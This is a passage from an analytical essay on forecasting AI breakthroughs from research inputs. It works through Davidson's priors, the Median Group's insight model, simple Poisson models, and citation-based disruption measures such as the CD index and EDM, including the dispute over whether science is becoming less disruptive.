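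This reply is sound in principle, but a rate is useful only if forecasters can estimate it. AI has had very few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, and the average of one every four years since AlexNet is based on only three. If breakthroughs occur at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the average wait runs from about 1.4 to 19 years. A company planning for the next decade would expect about seven breakthroughs if the average wait were 1.4 years, but probably none if it were 19.

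Estimating how the rate responds to inputs is even harder. Suppose the rate doubled from one breakthrough every four years, and a forecaster knew the old rate exactly. The forecaster would still need about 36 years of data after the change to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test. By then the field would have changed so much that the answer would be of little use.

AlexNet appeared in 2012, the transformer about five years later, GPT-2 about two years after that, and o1 about five years after GPT-2. Because AI research grew enormously over that time, a sceptic could take these gaps as a sign that extra inputs did not make breakthroughs more frequent. Someone who thinks each breakthrough takes more inputs than the last could say that inputs grew just enough to keep the rate steady. Three gaps are too few to rule out either explanation, or even a substantial increase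 in the rate.

Forecasters can get more data by studying smaller advances, which are far more numerous, and assuming that large ones respond to inputs in the same way. Progress in the chess program Stockfish gives a reason to doubt that assumption. The model that Erdil and colleagues fitted to this progress rarely produced a jump as large as the one Stockfish made in 2020.

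## How far the views differ when turned into forecasts

Because so few breakthroughs are on record, a forecast from research inputs depends heavily on assumptions about how those inputs lead to discoveries. Two published methods state such assumptions openly. Both forecast human-level AI rather than the next breakthrough, but each has a rule for calculating the chance of success from time, researchers or ideas, and a forecaster can apply similar rules to breakthroughs.

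### Davidson's method of counting failed attempts

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year AI became a field of research. Once a year, this person learns how much effort and computing power went into AI, and whether anyone has built human-level AI. Davidson defines human-level AI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, for no more money. He asks how likely this person should think it is that human-level AI will arrive by 2036, given that no one had built it by the end of 2020.

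He treats the history as a series of failed trials. The simplest way to estimate the chance that the next trial succeeds is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts it at 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. If each year is a trial, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of success is 1 in 66 in 2021 and 20% by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is much too high. By the same rule, researchers in 1956 should have expected human-level AI within a year with a probability of 50%, and within ten years with a probability of 91%. The ten-year figure would be 99% if each month counted as a trial. His own rule lets the forecaster choose the initial odds:

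p = 1/(1/f + n)

Here p is the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures, and f, the first-trial probability, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule is the case where f is one half. The full version also includes a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures reduce p. The formula above uses one, as Davidson does in most of his calculations.

The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is then:

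m/(1/f − 1 + n + m)

His central value for f is 1/300. The 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from a few decades without success. For the 16 years to 2036, the chance of success is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%.

Davidson chose f by comparing human-level AI with other kinds of problem. He lists eleven major achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years, but a list of only successes overstates how often such projects succeed. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1/170 chance of being settled each year. The data on conjectures are his best, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building human-level AI. He drew upper limits of around 1/100 from two further comparisons, with technologies that transformed work and with technologies that scientists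 are now trying to build. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and calls all his arguments for it fairly weak.

### Trials measured in researchers and compute

The calendar-year version ignores how many people are working on AI. In Davidson's preferred alternative, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He derives this from Jones's idea production function. If λ is 1 and β is above 0, the level of technology is proportional to cumulative researcher-years raised to the power 1/β, so each 1% rise in researcher-years improves the technology by a constant percentage. If each of these improvements has the same chance of producing human-level AI, so does each 1% rise in researcher-years. This turns the view that each advance takes more research than the last into a forecast, because once the total has doubled, the next trial takes twice as many researcher-years.

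Davidson set the odds for these trials by assuming that his calendar-year figures suited a field whose effort grew by 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. For AI he used 11%, based on growth in the number of published papers. At that rate, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many 1% increases in effort as a year in the typical field. The 64 years of failure therefore count as about 159 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. The chance of success by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

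In the compute version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop any AI system. Davidson assumed that five doublings of compute were equivalent to one doubling of cumulative researcher-years. He based this ratio on the gains in algorithmic efficiency that Hernandez and Brown measured. He expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036. The chance of human-level AI would be 7% if the most expensive training run then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

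His central estimate for compute is higher, at 15%, because he also gave weight to estimates of the computation performed by the human brain and by evolution. Some of these imply that no computer in the early decades was powerful enough for human-level AI, so the failures of that period are weak evidence about the future. The last column of the table applies a similar idea to all three versions by starting the count in 2000.

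| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with the count starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more cumulative researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's combined estimate for 2036 is 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. Switching from calendar years to compute raises the central figure almost fourfold, and increasing f from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the calendar-year figure about sixfold. His choice of comparison therefore matters at least as much as his choice of input.

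### Criticisms of the method

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) similarly argues that the conclusions depend heavily on the choice of comparison cases. Someone who thinks human-level AI is more like a mathematical conjecture than like the electric motor will get a different forecast from the same data on AI.

The method also deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do. It would give the same forecast whether the best program of 2020 could barely play draughts or could nearly pass for human. Davidson accepts that this makes his near-term figures too high. When he assumed that human-level AI would not arrive by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%.

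Another objection is that the odds of success cannot have been the same in every trial. If human-level AI needs several breakthroughs, it had almost no chance of arriving in the 1950s. Davidson tested versions in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. After about 50 years, these versions gave yearly odds within a factor of two of those from the simple version. But this was because the calculation left open how many steps remained, so there might have been only one left.

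Knowing how many steps remain could change the forecast a great deal, and would help a forecaster more than any count of researchers. Davidson calculates that, with Laplace's generous odds, the chance of success by 2036 is 20% if one step is missing, 4% if two independent steps are missing and less than 1% if three are.

Davidson also acknowledges that his rule does not account for why the field is growing. Fast growth can be a sign of earlier progress, but in his method it only increases the number of trials.

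The method is for events that have never happened, so a forecaster can't apply it directly to breakthroughs. Breakthroughs have happened several times, so the forecaster has successes to count as well as failures.

### The Median Group's list of insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a research organisation, tried to forecast human-level AI from the stock of ideas. Its model assumes that progress depends on accumulating insights, which let researchers achieve more with the same resources. In this model, more computing power cannot replace a missing insight, so the compute view is excluded from the start.

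The group listed major technical insights in the history of AI and who discovered them. According to Epoch AI, an insight qualified only if it seemed at least as significant as the LSTM. The group then fitted a straight line to the growth of the list since 1945. Users of the model guess what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model extends the line to estimate when researchers will find the rest.

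A simplified version shows how much the forecast depends on that guess. Suppose the line starts from zero in 1945, which gives 73 years of discoveries by 2018. If researchers had found 90% of the necessary insights by then, finding the rest would take about 8 years. If they had found half, it would take another 73 years, and if they had found a tenth, more than 650.

The length of the list doesn't affect this calculation, because a list twice as long would have twice as many insights per year but also twice as many still to come. The list's subjectivity matters more if it favors insights from some periods over others. The slope of the line would be wrong if the compilers remembered recent insights better than old ones, or judged old ones more generously because their influence was already clear.

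Users who don't want to guess a single share can choose a Pareto distribution instead. In one version, the chance that the total number of necessary insights is more than k times the number already found is k^(−a). With the simplified line and an exponent a of 0.22, the chance of having every necessary insight is about 3% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. Epoch AI lists almost the same chances for the Median Group's model (4%, 8% and 15%), with a median date after the year 3000. An exponent that low implies an even chance that researchers had found less than about 4% of the insights they needed.

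Epoch AI points out that the straight line could be wrong in either direction. If researchers found the easy insights first, later ones will come more slowly, but growing investment could make them come faster. The two effects might also have cancelled out in the past, so a straight line fits both the view that effort matters and the view that it does not. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five forecasting models by how much they trusted each one, they gave the insight model an average of 3% and Davidson's 28%.

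### Track records

A long-range forecast of a single event is hard to score. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2036, that will be consistent with Davidson's 8% and almost any other low probability. He suggested testing his method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, but left the test to later research.

His assumptions about inputs are easier to check. He called a $100 million training run by 2036 a conservative assumption, but in 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. Forecasting progress from inputs requires forecasting the inputs first, and those forecasts can prove wrong within a couple of years.

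The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarises the longer history of forecasts based on computing power alone. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the human brain and predicted human-level AI in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used a similar comparison to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra instead estimated the compute needed to train such a system and got a median date of about 2050. Two years later, according to Epoch AI, her median was 2040. These revisions of ten to thirty years suggest that a reliable trend in computing is not enough to date a discovery reliably.

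The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, which describes several years of AI development in detail. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress has been about 70–90% as fast as predicted. That is a respectable, though self-assessed, result for a detailed forecast. The score measures the overall pace of AI development, which could stay close to a forecast without any new breakthrough or despite an unexpected one.

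### Three forecasts from the same history

The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes four breakthroughs in the 13 calendar years from 2012 to 2024: AlexNet, the transformer, large-scale pretraining and o1. The resulting rate is slightly higher than the one breakthrough every four years used earlier, which excluded AlexNet because the period began with it.

It also assumes that the number of researchers had long been growing, and kept growing, at a continuous rate of 20% a year, or about 22% from one year to the next. There is little evidence for this figure. In a rough estimate of all the AI research ever done, niplav (2025) assumed growth of 15–40% a year since 2012.

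Three simple models can then give the chance of at least one more breakthrough in the next three years:

- In the calendar model, breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate per year, whatever happens to research inputs.
- In the proportional model, the rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so each researcher-year has the same chance of success.
- In the rising-cost model, each breakthrough takes, on average, the same percentage increase in cumulative researcher-years.

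All three use the Poisson formula, in which the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the expected number.

The calendar model uses the past rate of four breakthroughs in 13 years, or 0.31 a year. At that rate, the expected number in three years is 0.92, and the chance of at least one is 60%.

The other two models need a unit of research effort. Here that unit is the "current year", the work the field does in one year at its present size. A field that has always grown at a continuous 20% a year has done 1/0.2, or five, current years of work in its whole history, about 4.63 of them in the last 13 years.

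In the proportional model, four breakthroughs in 4.63 current years of work give a rate of 0.86 per current year. If growth continues, the next three years will contain 4.11 current years of work, so the expected number of breakthroughs is 3.55 and the chance of at least one is 97%. If the number of researchers stops growing, they will contain only three current years of work, so the expected number falls to 2.59 and the chance of at least one to 93%.

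In the rising-cost model, the expected number of breakthroughs depends on the percentage increase in cumulative effort, so the calculation uses logarithms. Over the 13 years, the natural logarithm of cumulative effort rose by 0.2 × 13, or 2.6. There were four breakthroughs, or 1.54 per unit of increase. If growth continues, the logarithm rises by another 0.6 in three years. The expected number of breakthroughs is then 0.92 and the chance of at least one is 60%, as in the calendar model. If the number of researchers stays flat, cumulative effort rises from the equivalent of five years' work at the current level to eight. The logarithm of 8/5 is 0.47, so the expected number is 0.72 and the chance of at least one is 51%.

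| Model | Chance within three years if researchers grow 20% a year | Chance if their number stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 60% | 60% |
| Proportional | 97% | 93% |
| Rising-cost | 60% | 51% |

The calendar and rising-cost models agree exactly as long as growth is steady, because a field that grows at a constant rate raises its cumulative effort by the same percentage every year. Research effort has no influence on breakthroughs in the calendar model, whereas they depend on it entirely in the rising-cost model. Even so, only a change in the growth rate can distinguish the two models, however long the history of steady growth and however accurately historians date the breakthroughs.

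Davidson's calendar-year and researcher-year figures are related in the same way. They would be identical if AI had grown by 4.3% a year, the rate he took as typical. The difference between 4% and 8% comes entirely from comparing AI with other fields, because AI's steady growth alone could not have produced it.

Even if the number of researchers stayed flat, it would take a long time to tell the calendar model from the rising-cost model. Over ten years, the calendar model would give about 3.1 breakthroughs on average and the rising-cost model about 1.7. Exactly two breakthroughs would be almost equally likely under either, with a probability of 22% under the calendar model and 26% under the rising-cost model. The proportional model is easier to test because it would give about 8.6.

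AI's record of four breakthroughs in 13 years is weak evidence against the proportional model. If breakthroughs were proportional to researchers, about 79% of them should have come in the second half of that period, when the field was larger, but two came in each half. An even split has a 17% chance in the proportional model and a 38% chance in the other two models.

Davidson has other reasons to reject a version of his method that counts every researcher-year as one trial. In a growing field, this version concentrates most of the chance of success in a short period, which he thinks assumes too much knowledge of how hard the problem is. Even after a thousand years of failure, a forecaster using it would be just as confident of success in the following year. It also conflicts with his impression that major breakthroughs do not become more frequent with each successive 1% improvement in technology.

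Milder versions of the effort view give less extreme forecasts. If the rate of breakthroughs had an elasticity of 0.4 with respect to the number of researchers, as the AI Impacts survey suggests for progress in general, the chance of one within three years would be 81% with continued growth and 77% without it.

### Using compute as the input

The compute view uses the same equations with experimental compute in place of researchers. Suppose experimental compute grew 3.3-fold every year from 2012 to 2024, the recent growth rate of the world's stock of AI chips. If breakthroughs were proportional to compute and this growth continued, about 140 of them would arrive in the next three years. Supporters of the compute view don't expect that many, so they need a model in which each breakthrough takes more compute than the last.

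The rising-cost model again gives a 60% chance if compute keeps growing at the old rate. The chance falls to 32% if experimental compute stops growing, compared with 51% if the number of researchers stops growing. Compute has grown so quickly that a field using the same amount each year soon falls far below its earlier trend. The compute and researcher versions therefore make different forecasts only when at least one input departs from its trend.

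The assumed growth rate for researchers matters less. With niplav's rates of 15% and 40% a year, the proportional model gives 92% and more than 99% if growth continues, and the rising-cost model gives 54% and 47% if the number of researchers stays flat. A forecaster also doesn't need to know how many researcher-years the field has accumulated, which niplav estimates at anywhere from 150,000 to 5.4 million, because the rising-cost model needs only the percentage increase.

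### Two, four or eight breakthroughs

The number of breakthroughs has a much larger effect, and forecasters disagree about which advances to count. Someone who accepts only new network designs might list AlexNet and the transformer. Someone with a lower threshold could add four more, such as generative adversarial networks, residual networks, AlphaGo and diffusion models, to reach eight. The calendar model then gives these results:

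| Breakthroughs counted, 2012–2024 | Expected in the next three years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 60% |
| 8 | 1.85 | 84% |

The rising-cost model gives the same figures if growth continues. Changing the number of breakthroughs from two to eight shifts the forecast by 47 percentage points, while stopping all hiring shifts it by only nine points in the rising-cost model.

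Even if forecasters agreed on a list of four breakthroughs and the true rate were constant, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of another within three years would run from 22% to 91%. That range includes the forecasts from the calendar and rising-cost models, with or without further growth in the number of researchers.

A longer list would narrow the interval, but only if its compilers applied the same standard to every year. If they included more advances from recent years because they remembered those better, breakthroughs would seem to become more frequent as the field grew, and the proportional model would seem to fit the record better than it really did.

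## Whether breakthroughs and remaining ideas can be measured

Forecasters can use citations to judge every year's research by one standard, because a computer can apply the same rule to millions of papers regardless of which became famous. A forecast from research inputs also needs an estimate of how many promising ideas remain, which the Median Group left its users to guess.

### The CD index

The CD (consolidation–disruption) index scores a paper by what later authors cite along with it. When a paper replaces earlier work, later authors should cite the paper and stop citing what it replaced. Someone who uses a transformer today may cite the 2017 paper that introduced it, but has little reason to cite the LSTM translation systems in that paper's reference list. When a paper refines earlier work, later authors tend to cite both.

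To score a paper P, researchers sort later papers, usually those from the next five years, into three groups and count them:

- F is the number that cite P but none of P's references.
- B is the number that cite both P and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of P's references but not P.

The score is then:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose that of five later papers, three cite only P, one cites P and one of its references, and one cites only a reference. The score is (3 − 1)/5, or 0.4. It would be 1 if all five cited P and none of its references, and −1 if all five cited P and at least one of its references. Papers that cite only P's references pull the score towards 0.

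Small changes to a reference list can change the score. If P had also cited a popular textbook, and two of the three papers in the F group cited it too, those two would move to the B group. The score would fall to (1 − 3)/5, or −0.4, even though P's findings were the same. If another twenty papers cited the textbook but not P, the score would be −0.08. Yang (2026) reports in *How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?* that this sensitivity has led several researchers to call for closer study of the index before it is widely used.

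The index is also slow, since a paper from 2024 will not have a full five-year score until 2029. Some advances never get a score because companies do not always publish their methods. For example, OpenAI announced o1 without a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

### The dispute over declining disruptiveness

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found that the average score had fallen for decades. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), an earlier version, shows that the fall was steepest in the early decades and that patents began to level off between 2000 and 2005. The words in titles also became less varied, and authors increasingly repeated word combinations from earlier titles.

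The number of highly disruptive papers and patents, however, stayed about the same. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a later analysis of 41 million papers by Linzhuo Li, Yiling Lin and Lingfei Wu. It also found a stable number of highly disruptive papers, although the share of papers with a score above 0 fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020.

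The number of disruptive papers matters more to a forecaster than the average index score. If the index measures disruptiveness correctly, a steady number of disruptive papers from a growing workforce fits both the calendar model and the rising-cost model but counts against the proportional model.

Critics doubt that it does. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both 0, so the paper scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 in the original data. A bug in the plotting software left them out of the charts of score distributions, but they still counted towards the averages. Without them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

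In the SciSciNet database, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of these papers and found that 93 did cite earlier work. They concluded that the average score fell mostly because record-keeping improved, so fewer papers received a false score of 1.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that many of the SciSciNet records without references were not research. They included editorials, obituaries and 456 "For Dummies" guides. Such material fell from 40% of the critics' sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010. Web of Science, the commercial database behind the original result, contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics looked up, and had references for 45 of those 48.

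Park and colleagues then repeated the analysis without the papers that had no references. In SciSciNet, the average paper's percentile rank still fell by 15.5 points between 1945 and 2010. In the Web of Science data, the index fell by 0.082 in a regression that adjusted for missing references. That drop is almost as large as the gap between an average paper (0.040) and an average Nobel-winning one (0.131).

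Both sides also shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number each paper made and received. Holst and colleagues found that the average score fell almost as much in the shuffled data, where citations no longer reflect which work replaced which. Park and colleagues answered that shuffling hardly changes R, so the averages for the real and shuffled data would move together in any case. When they left R out of the formula, the score still declined in the real data but not in the shuffled data.

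The reply makes it unlikely that missing references explain the whole decline. The critics' test on Web of Science was also too broad, because it removed every paper with a score of 1, including any that deserved that score. But Nobel prizewinning papers and average papers differ by only 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, which suggests that the index is poor at recognising breakthroughs.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. In the final title of their article, as given by their university, VUB (2026), the critics claim only that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that the two sides still disagree about whether the critics correctly reconstructed the original sample. Few outsiders can check the reconstruction because Web of Science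 is not openly available.

### Longer reference lists

Another criticism is that citation inflation, the growth in the number of references per paper, can lower a paper's score. Suppose that anyone who cites P has a 2% chance of also citing any given one of its references. If P has 10 references, about 18% of the papers that cite it will also cite at least one of them. If P has 40, about 55% will. Leaving R aside, the longer reference list alone lowers P's score from 0.63 to −0.11. This matters for AI, where reference lists have also grown.

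Wu and colleagues describe two studies by Alexander Petersen and co-authors that make this argument. In the first, a computer model of citation inflation reproduced the decline. In the second, they controlled for such effects in papers from 1995 to 2015 and found a trend no larger than noise. Wu and colleagues object that the second study starts after the steepest part of the decline and excludes papers with more than 1,000 citations. That limit is a serious problem for studying breakthroughs, since it would exclude the transformer paper.

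Wu and colleagues compiled 105 studies of whether disruptiveness has changed over time, and a large majority report a decline. Some do not use citations but measure the wording of patents, how often leading companies lose their position, or the features of new mobile phones and cars. These are useful because missing references and longer reference lists cannot affect them.

However, the total of 105 is less persuasive than it looks. The inventory's authors include all three from the 2023 paper, and they found most of the studies by searching for work that cited that paper or three related ones. Many of the studies apply similar formulas to the same databases, so they can share errors. The list of evidence for a decline even includes Holst and colleagues' critique, because its regressions still showed a significant fall.

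### Conflicting results for AI

The inventory's entries on AI do not agree with one another:

- Likun Cao and Xintong Cai studied AI patents from 1976 to 2020 and found a noticeable decline over the last two decades in nearly every branch.
- Xuli Tang and colleagues studied 646,100 AI papers from 1950 to 2019. Average disruptiveness fell until 2014 and then rose sharply as deep learning spread.
- Kun Tang and colleagues used the meaning of the text instead of citations, and found that AI researchers' papers became less disruptive between 1961 and 2023.
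- A master's thesis by B. H. P. van Zutphen covers 1980 to 2020 and found that AI papers were still becoming less disruptive in the most recent years.
- Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues found that AI researchers who moved from universities to companies produced less disruptive work afterwards.

In another entry, economics papers that used machine learning were more disruptive than other economics papers, and the gap widened after 2010.

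The rise in the average score that Xuli Tang and colleagues found after 2014 fits the history of the field, since AlexNet won its competition in 2012, but it does not show that breakthroughs became more frequent. After AlexNet, many researchers applied deep networks to new tasks, and later authors could cite their papers without citing the older methods for the same task. A single breakthrough can raise the scores of thousands of follow-up papers, so a higher average shows that a breakthrough happened, but not how many there were.

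### Nine years of submissions to an AI conference

In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) looked for disruptive papers among all 36,113 submissions that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences on neural networks, received from 2017 to 2025. Submissions grew from 489 in 2017 to 2,593 in 2020 and 11,663 in 2025, doubling about every 21 months on average.

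Huang relied mainly on the Embedding Disruptiveness Measure (EDM), which Kim and colleagues had used to find simultaneous discoveries in physics. A program follows chains of citations and gives each paper two vectors (lists of numbers), one describing the work that led up to it and the other the work that followed. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction and rises as the angle between them grows.

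The average EDM score stayed close to 0.76, without the steady decline that Park and colleagues had found in science as a whole. Huang calls the trend essentially flat, though yearly averages ranged from 0.747 in 2024 to 0.823 in 2017. That difference is about two thirds of the standard deviation among individual papers, although 2017 also had the fewest submissions.

A flat average across more papers could mean many more disruptive papers in total. If 10% of submissions had passed a fixed threshold for disruptiveness every year, 49 would have passed in 2017 and 1,166 in 2025. Even if the share had halved to 5% by 2025, 583 would have passed that year. For the number to stay at 49, the share would have had to fall to 0.4%. If the share stayed roughly constant, the number of disruptive papers grew roughly in proportion to the field, as the effort view predicts.

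However, EDM cannot confirm this because it is a relative measure. It compares the work before and after a paper within one citation network, and its scores aren't tied to any quantity outside that network, such as the compute a method saves. A paper that sends fifty later papers in a new direction can score as high as one that redirects the entire field. If ICLR grew by adding new specialities, each with its own small changes of direction, the number of high scores could rise 24-fold without another advance like the transformer. Breakthroughs could also save more compute each year without changing the average score.

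Huang suggests that nine years may be too short to show a change, that AI may produce incremental and disruptive work in steady proportions, or that the growth in submissions may dilute the effect of the few disruptive papers. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How well four measures agree

Huang compared EDM with three alternatives: the CD index, node2vec and ratings from a language model. Node2vec also turns the citation network into lists of numbers, but it doesn't use the direction of citations. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each paper's disruptive potential from 0 to 10 based on its title and abstract.

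The comparison tested each measure in two ways. The first test was whether it gave high scores to the 739 papers most cited by other ICLR papers, about 2% of the total. The second was whether it agreed with another AI system, a Claude model, that had labelled 50 papers as disruptive or not. The results are given as AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a measure ranks a random paper from the target group above a random paper from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

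| Measure | Share of papers scored | AUC for the most-cited papers | AUC for the AI system's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 62% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| CD index | 35% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| node2vec | 18% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Language model's rating | 100% | 0.42 | 0.75 |

EDM did best at finding highly cited papers, but citations measure popularity, and a popular paper may be a widely used refinement. On the AI system's labels, EDM did no better than guessing. Those labels are weak evidence, because the Claude model labelled the 50 papers twice and the two runs agreed on only two disruptive papers. Huang therefore counted all nine that either run had chosen. The language model's good result on this test mainly reflects agreement between two AI systems on what sounds disruptive in an abstract.

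EDM also misses some important papers. It ranked a 2021 paper on score-based generative modelling at the 26th percentile, although the paper won an award at ICLR and is widely thought to have shaped its field. The paper extended an existing line of research, so later work resembled what came before it.

A bigger problem is that EDM's ranking of individual papers depends on how it is computed. When Huang generated the citation chains in a different order and used fewer of them, the new ranking had a slightly negative correlation with the original. Even with the same procedure, rankings from different random starting points had a correlation of only about 0.55. Averages over thousands of papers were more stable, but EDM cannot reliably identify individual breakthroughs.

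### Reviewers' scores

ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores, so Huang could test whether experts recognise disruptive work when they first read it. A paper's average review score had practically no correlation with its later EDM score (−0.003). Accepted and rejected papers had nearly identical average EDM scores (0.760 and 0.762), and 10.3% of the rejected papers were in the top tenth by EDM score, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones.

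If this is right, a forecaster cannot learn which submissions will change the field by asking reviewers. But noise would also produce a low correlation between reviewers' judgments and EDM. If EDM's ranking of individual papers is partly arbitrary, even perfect reviewers' judgments would correlate weakly with it. Reviewers are also inconsistent. Huang cites an experiment at another AI conference in which two committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the same 166 papers.

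The number of rejected papers in the comparison is also unclear, because Huang gives the same percentages once for 13,716 rejected papers and once for the 7,167 that later reappeared elsewhere. The other 71% of rejected papers never reappeared, and nobody knows what they would have led to.

Another gap in the data is that Huang counted only citations between ICLR papers. AlexNet, the transformer, GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1 all first appeared elsewhere, so none of them has a score, and the network doesn't record that thousands of ICLR papers build on the transformer.

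Huang also tried to classify papers by how they changed the field, and 22% of all submissions fell into at least one category. A paper counts as a "topic initiator" if its topic's share of submissions at least doubles in the following years. This test depends only on the paper's topic and year, so every paper on a topic that is about to become popular passes, even a minor one. Huang's finding that topics grew 7.55 times as much after such papers as after others therefore follows largely from the definition.

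Huang found very few simultaneous discoveries. Of 483,809 pairs of similar papers from the same year, only 162 had enough citations and clear enough topics to count as candidates, and just four of those were on the same topic. But AI researchers usually post papers online before a conference, so the slower team may cite the faster one or abandon the project. AI researchers may therefore often duplicate each other's work, even though few duplicates are recorded.

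### Weitzman's recombinant growth

Counting the ideas that remain is harder, because nobody has written papers about them yet. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a theory of "recombinant growth", in which new ideas come from combining old ones. If a field has A ideas, the number of possible pairs is A(A − 1)/2. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and 1,000 make 499,500. Each successful combination becomes a new idea that researchers can combine with all the others.

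Testing a combination of ideas takes time and money, so a field can test only a limited number each year. At first, growth may be slow because there are few ideas to combine. Later, the number of possible combinations outgrows any realistic capacity to test them, and progress depends on how much society spends on testing. In AI, testing an idea usually means running an experiment, so experimental compute would be a likely bottleneck. The stock of untested ideas would also be practically unlimited.

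An unlimited number of combinations does not guarantee an unlimited number of good ones, however. If 1% of the pairs from 100 ideas are useful, there are about 50 useful pairs, and researchers need about 100 tests to find each one. If only one in 10,000 of the pairs from 1,000 ideas is useful, there are still about 50, but finding each one takes about 10,000 tests. Useful ideas can therefore become much harder to find even as the number of combinations grows a hundredfold. Forecasting breakthroughs with Weitzman's theory requires knowing the success rate and how it changes, which counting pairs cannot provide.

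Not every breakthrough is a new combination, either. Researchers had used attention, the transformer's main mechanism, together with LSTMs for several years before "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) showed that attention worked better without the LSTM.

### Predicting which ideas researchers will combine

If most combinations are useless, a forecaster could try to predict which ones researchers will take up. In 2023 Mario Krenn and colleagues tested this on AI research. From the titles and abstracts of more than 100,000 papers, they built a network of over 64,000 concepts, linking two concepts whenever they appeared together in a paper. They then gave programs the network as it stood in an earlier year and had them rank unlinked pairs of concepts by how likely each pair was to become linked within the next few years, a task known as link prediction.

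Krenn and colleagues compared ten methods. The best had AUC values above 0.9 and used hand-chosen features of the network, such as how many links each concept already had and how many neighbours the two concepts shared. They did better than methods that learned directly from the network.

That is a good result, but AUC does not measure the share of predictions that come true, which can be low when few pairs become linked. Suppose that a method has an AUC of 0.93 and that one in every 1,000 unlinked pairs will become linked. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about 4% of the pairs in the method's top 1% will become linked. This is 40 times better than choosing at random and could help a researcher looking for a project.

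Even the correct predictions are mostly about popularity. A concept that already has thousands of links, such as reinforcement learning, is likely to gain more, and two concepts with many shared neighbours are likely to be linked. The method also counts a new link the same whether the paper that makes it changes the field or is soon forgotten. MacIntyre's objection applies in practice too, because the method cannot predict links to a concept that does not exist yet. Before 2017, it could not have included the transformer.

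### Gaps in the network of concepts

Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, used a similar network to look for combinations that lead to further research. Their data cover 34 million papers from all fields, published between 1900 and 2020. They say a paper opens a knowledge gap when it links two concepts for the first time and that link closes a ring of concepts whose middle is still empty. They detected these rings with persistent homology, a mathematical method for finding holes in data.

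In one of their examples, from language research, a chain of links before 1993 ran from statistical methods for tagging words to simple models of word pairs, then to natural-language understanding, and finally to large collections of annotated text. The Penn Treebank, a large body of text with its grammar marked up, linked the two ends directly, creating a ring of four concepts with unexplored connections across the middle. It became a standard resource for the field. In another example, a 1994 paper on computing with DNA opened a gap that other researchers closed about two years later.

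0.84% of papers opened a gap, twice the share in a network with shuffled concepts. Compared with papers that combined no new pair of concepts, those that opened a gap were 57% more likely to be among the most-cited 1% for their field and year. They also scored 2.1 percentile points higher on the CD index. They received fewer citations than papers with other new combinations in the first five years but more over twenty, which suggests researchers were slow to recognise their value.

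The difference in disruptiveness is real on average but too small to identify breakthroughs. If about 1% of ordinary papers are among the most cited, then about 1.6% of papers that open a gap are. Because so few papers open gaps, they would make up only about 1.3% of the most-cited papers, so a forecaster who watched only for gaps would miss nearly all of the most-cited work.

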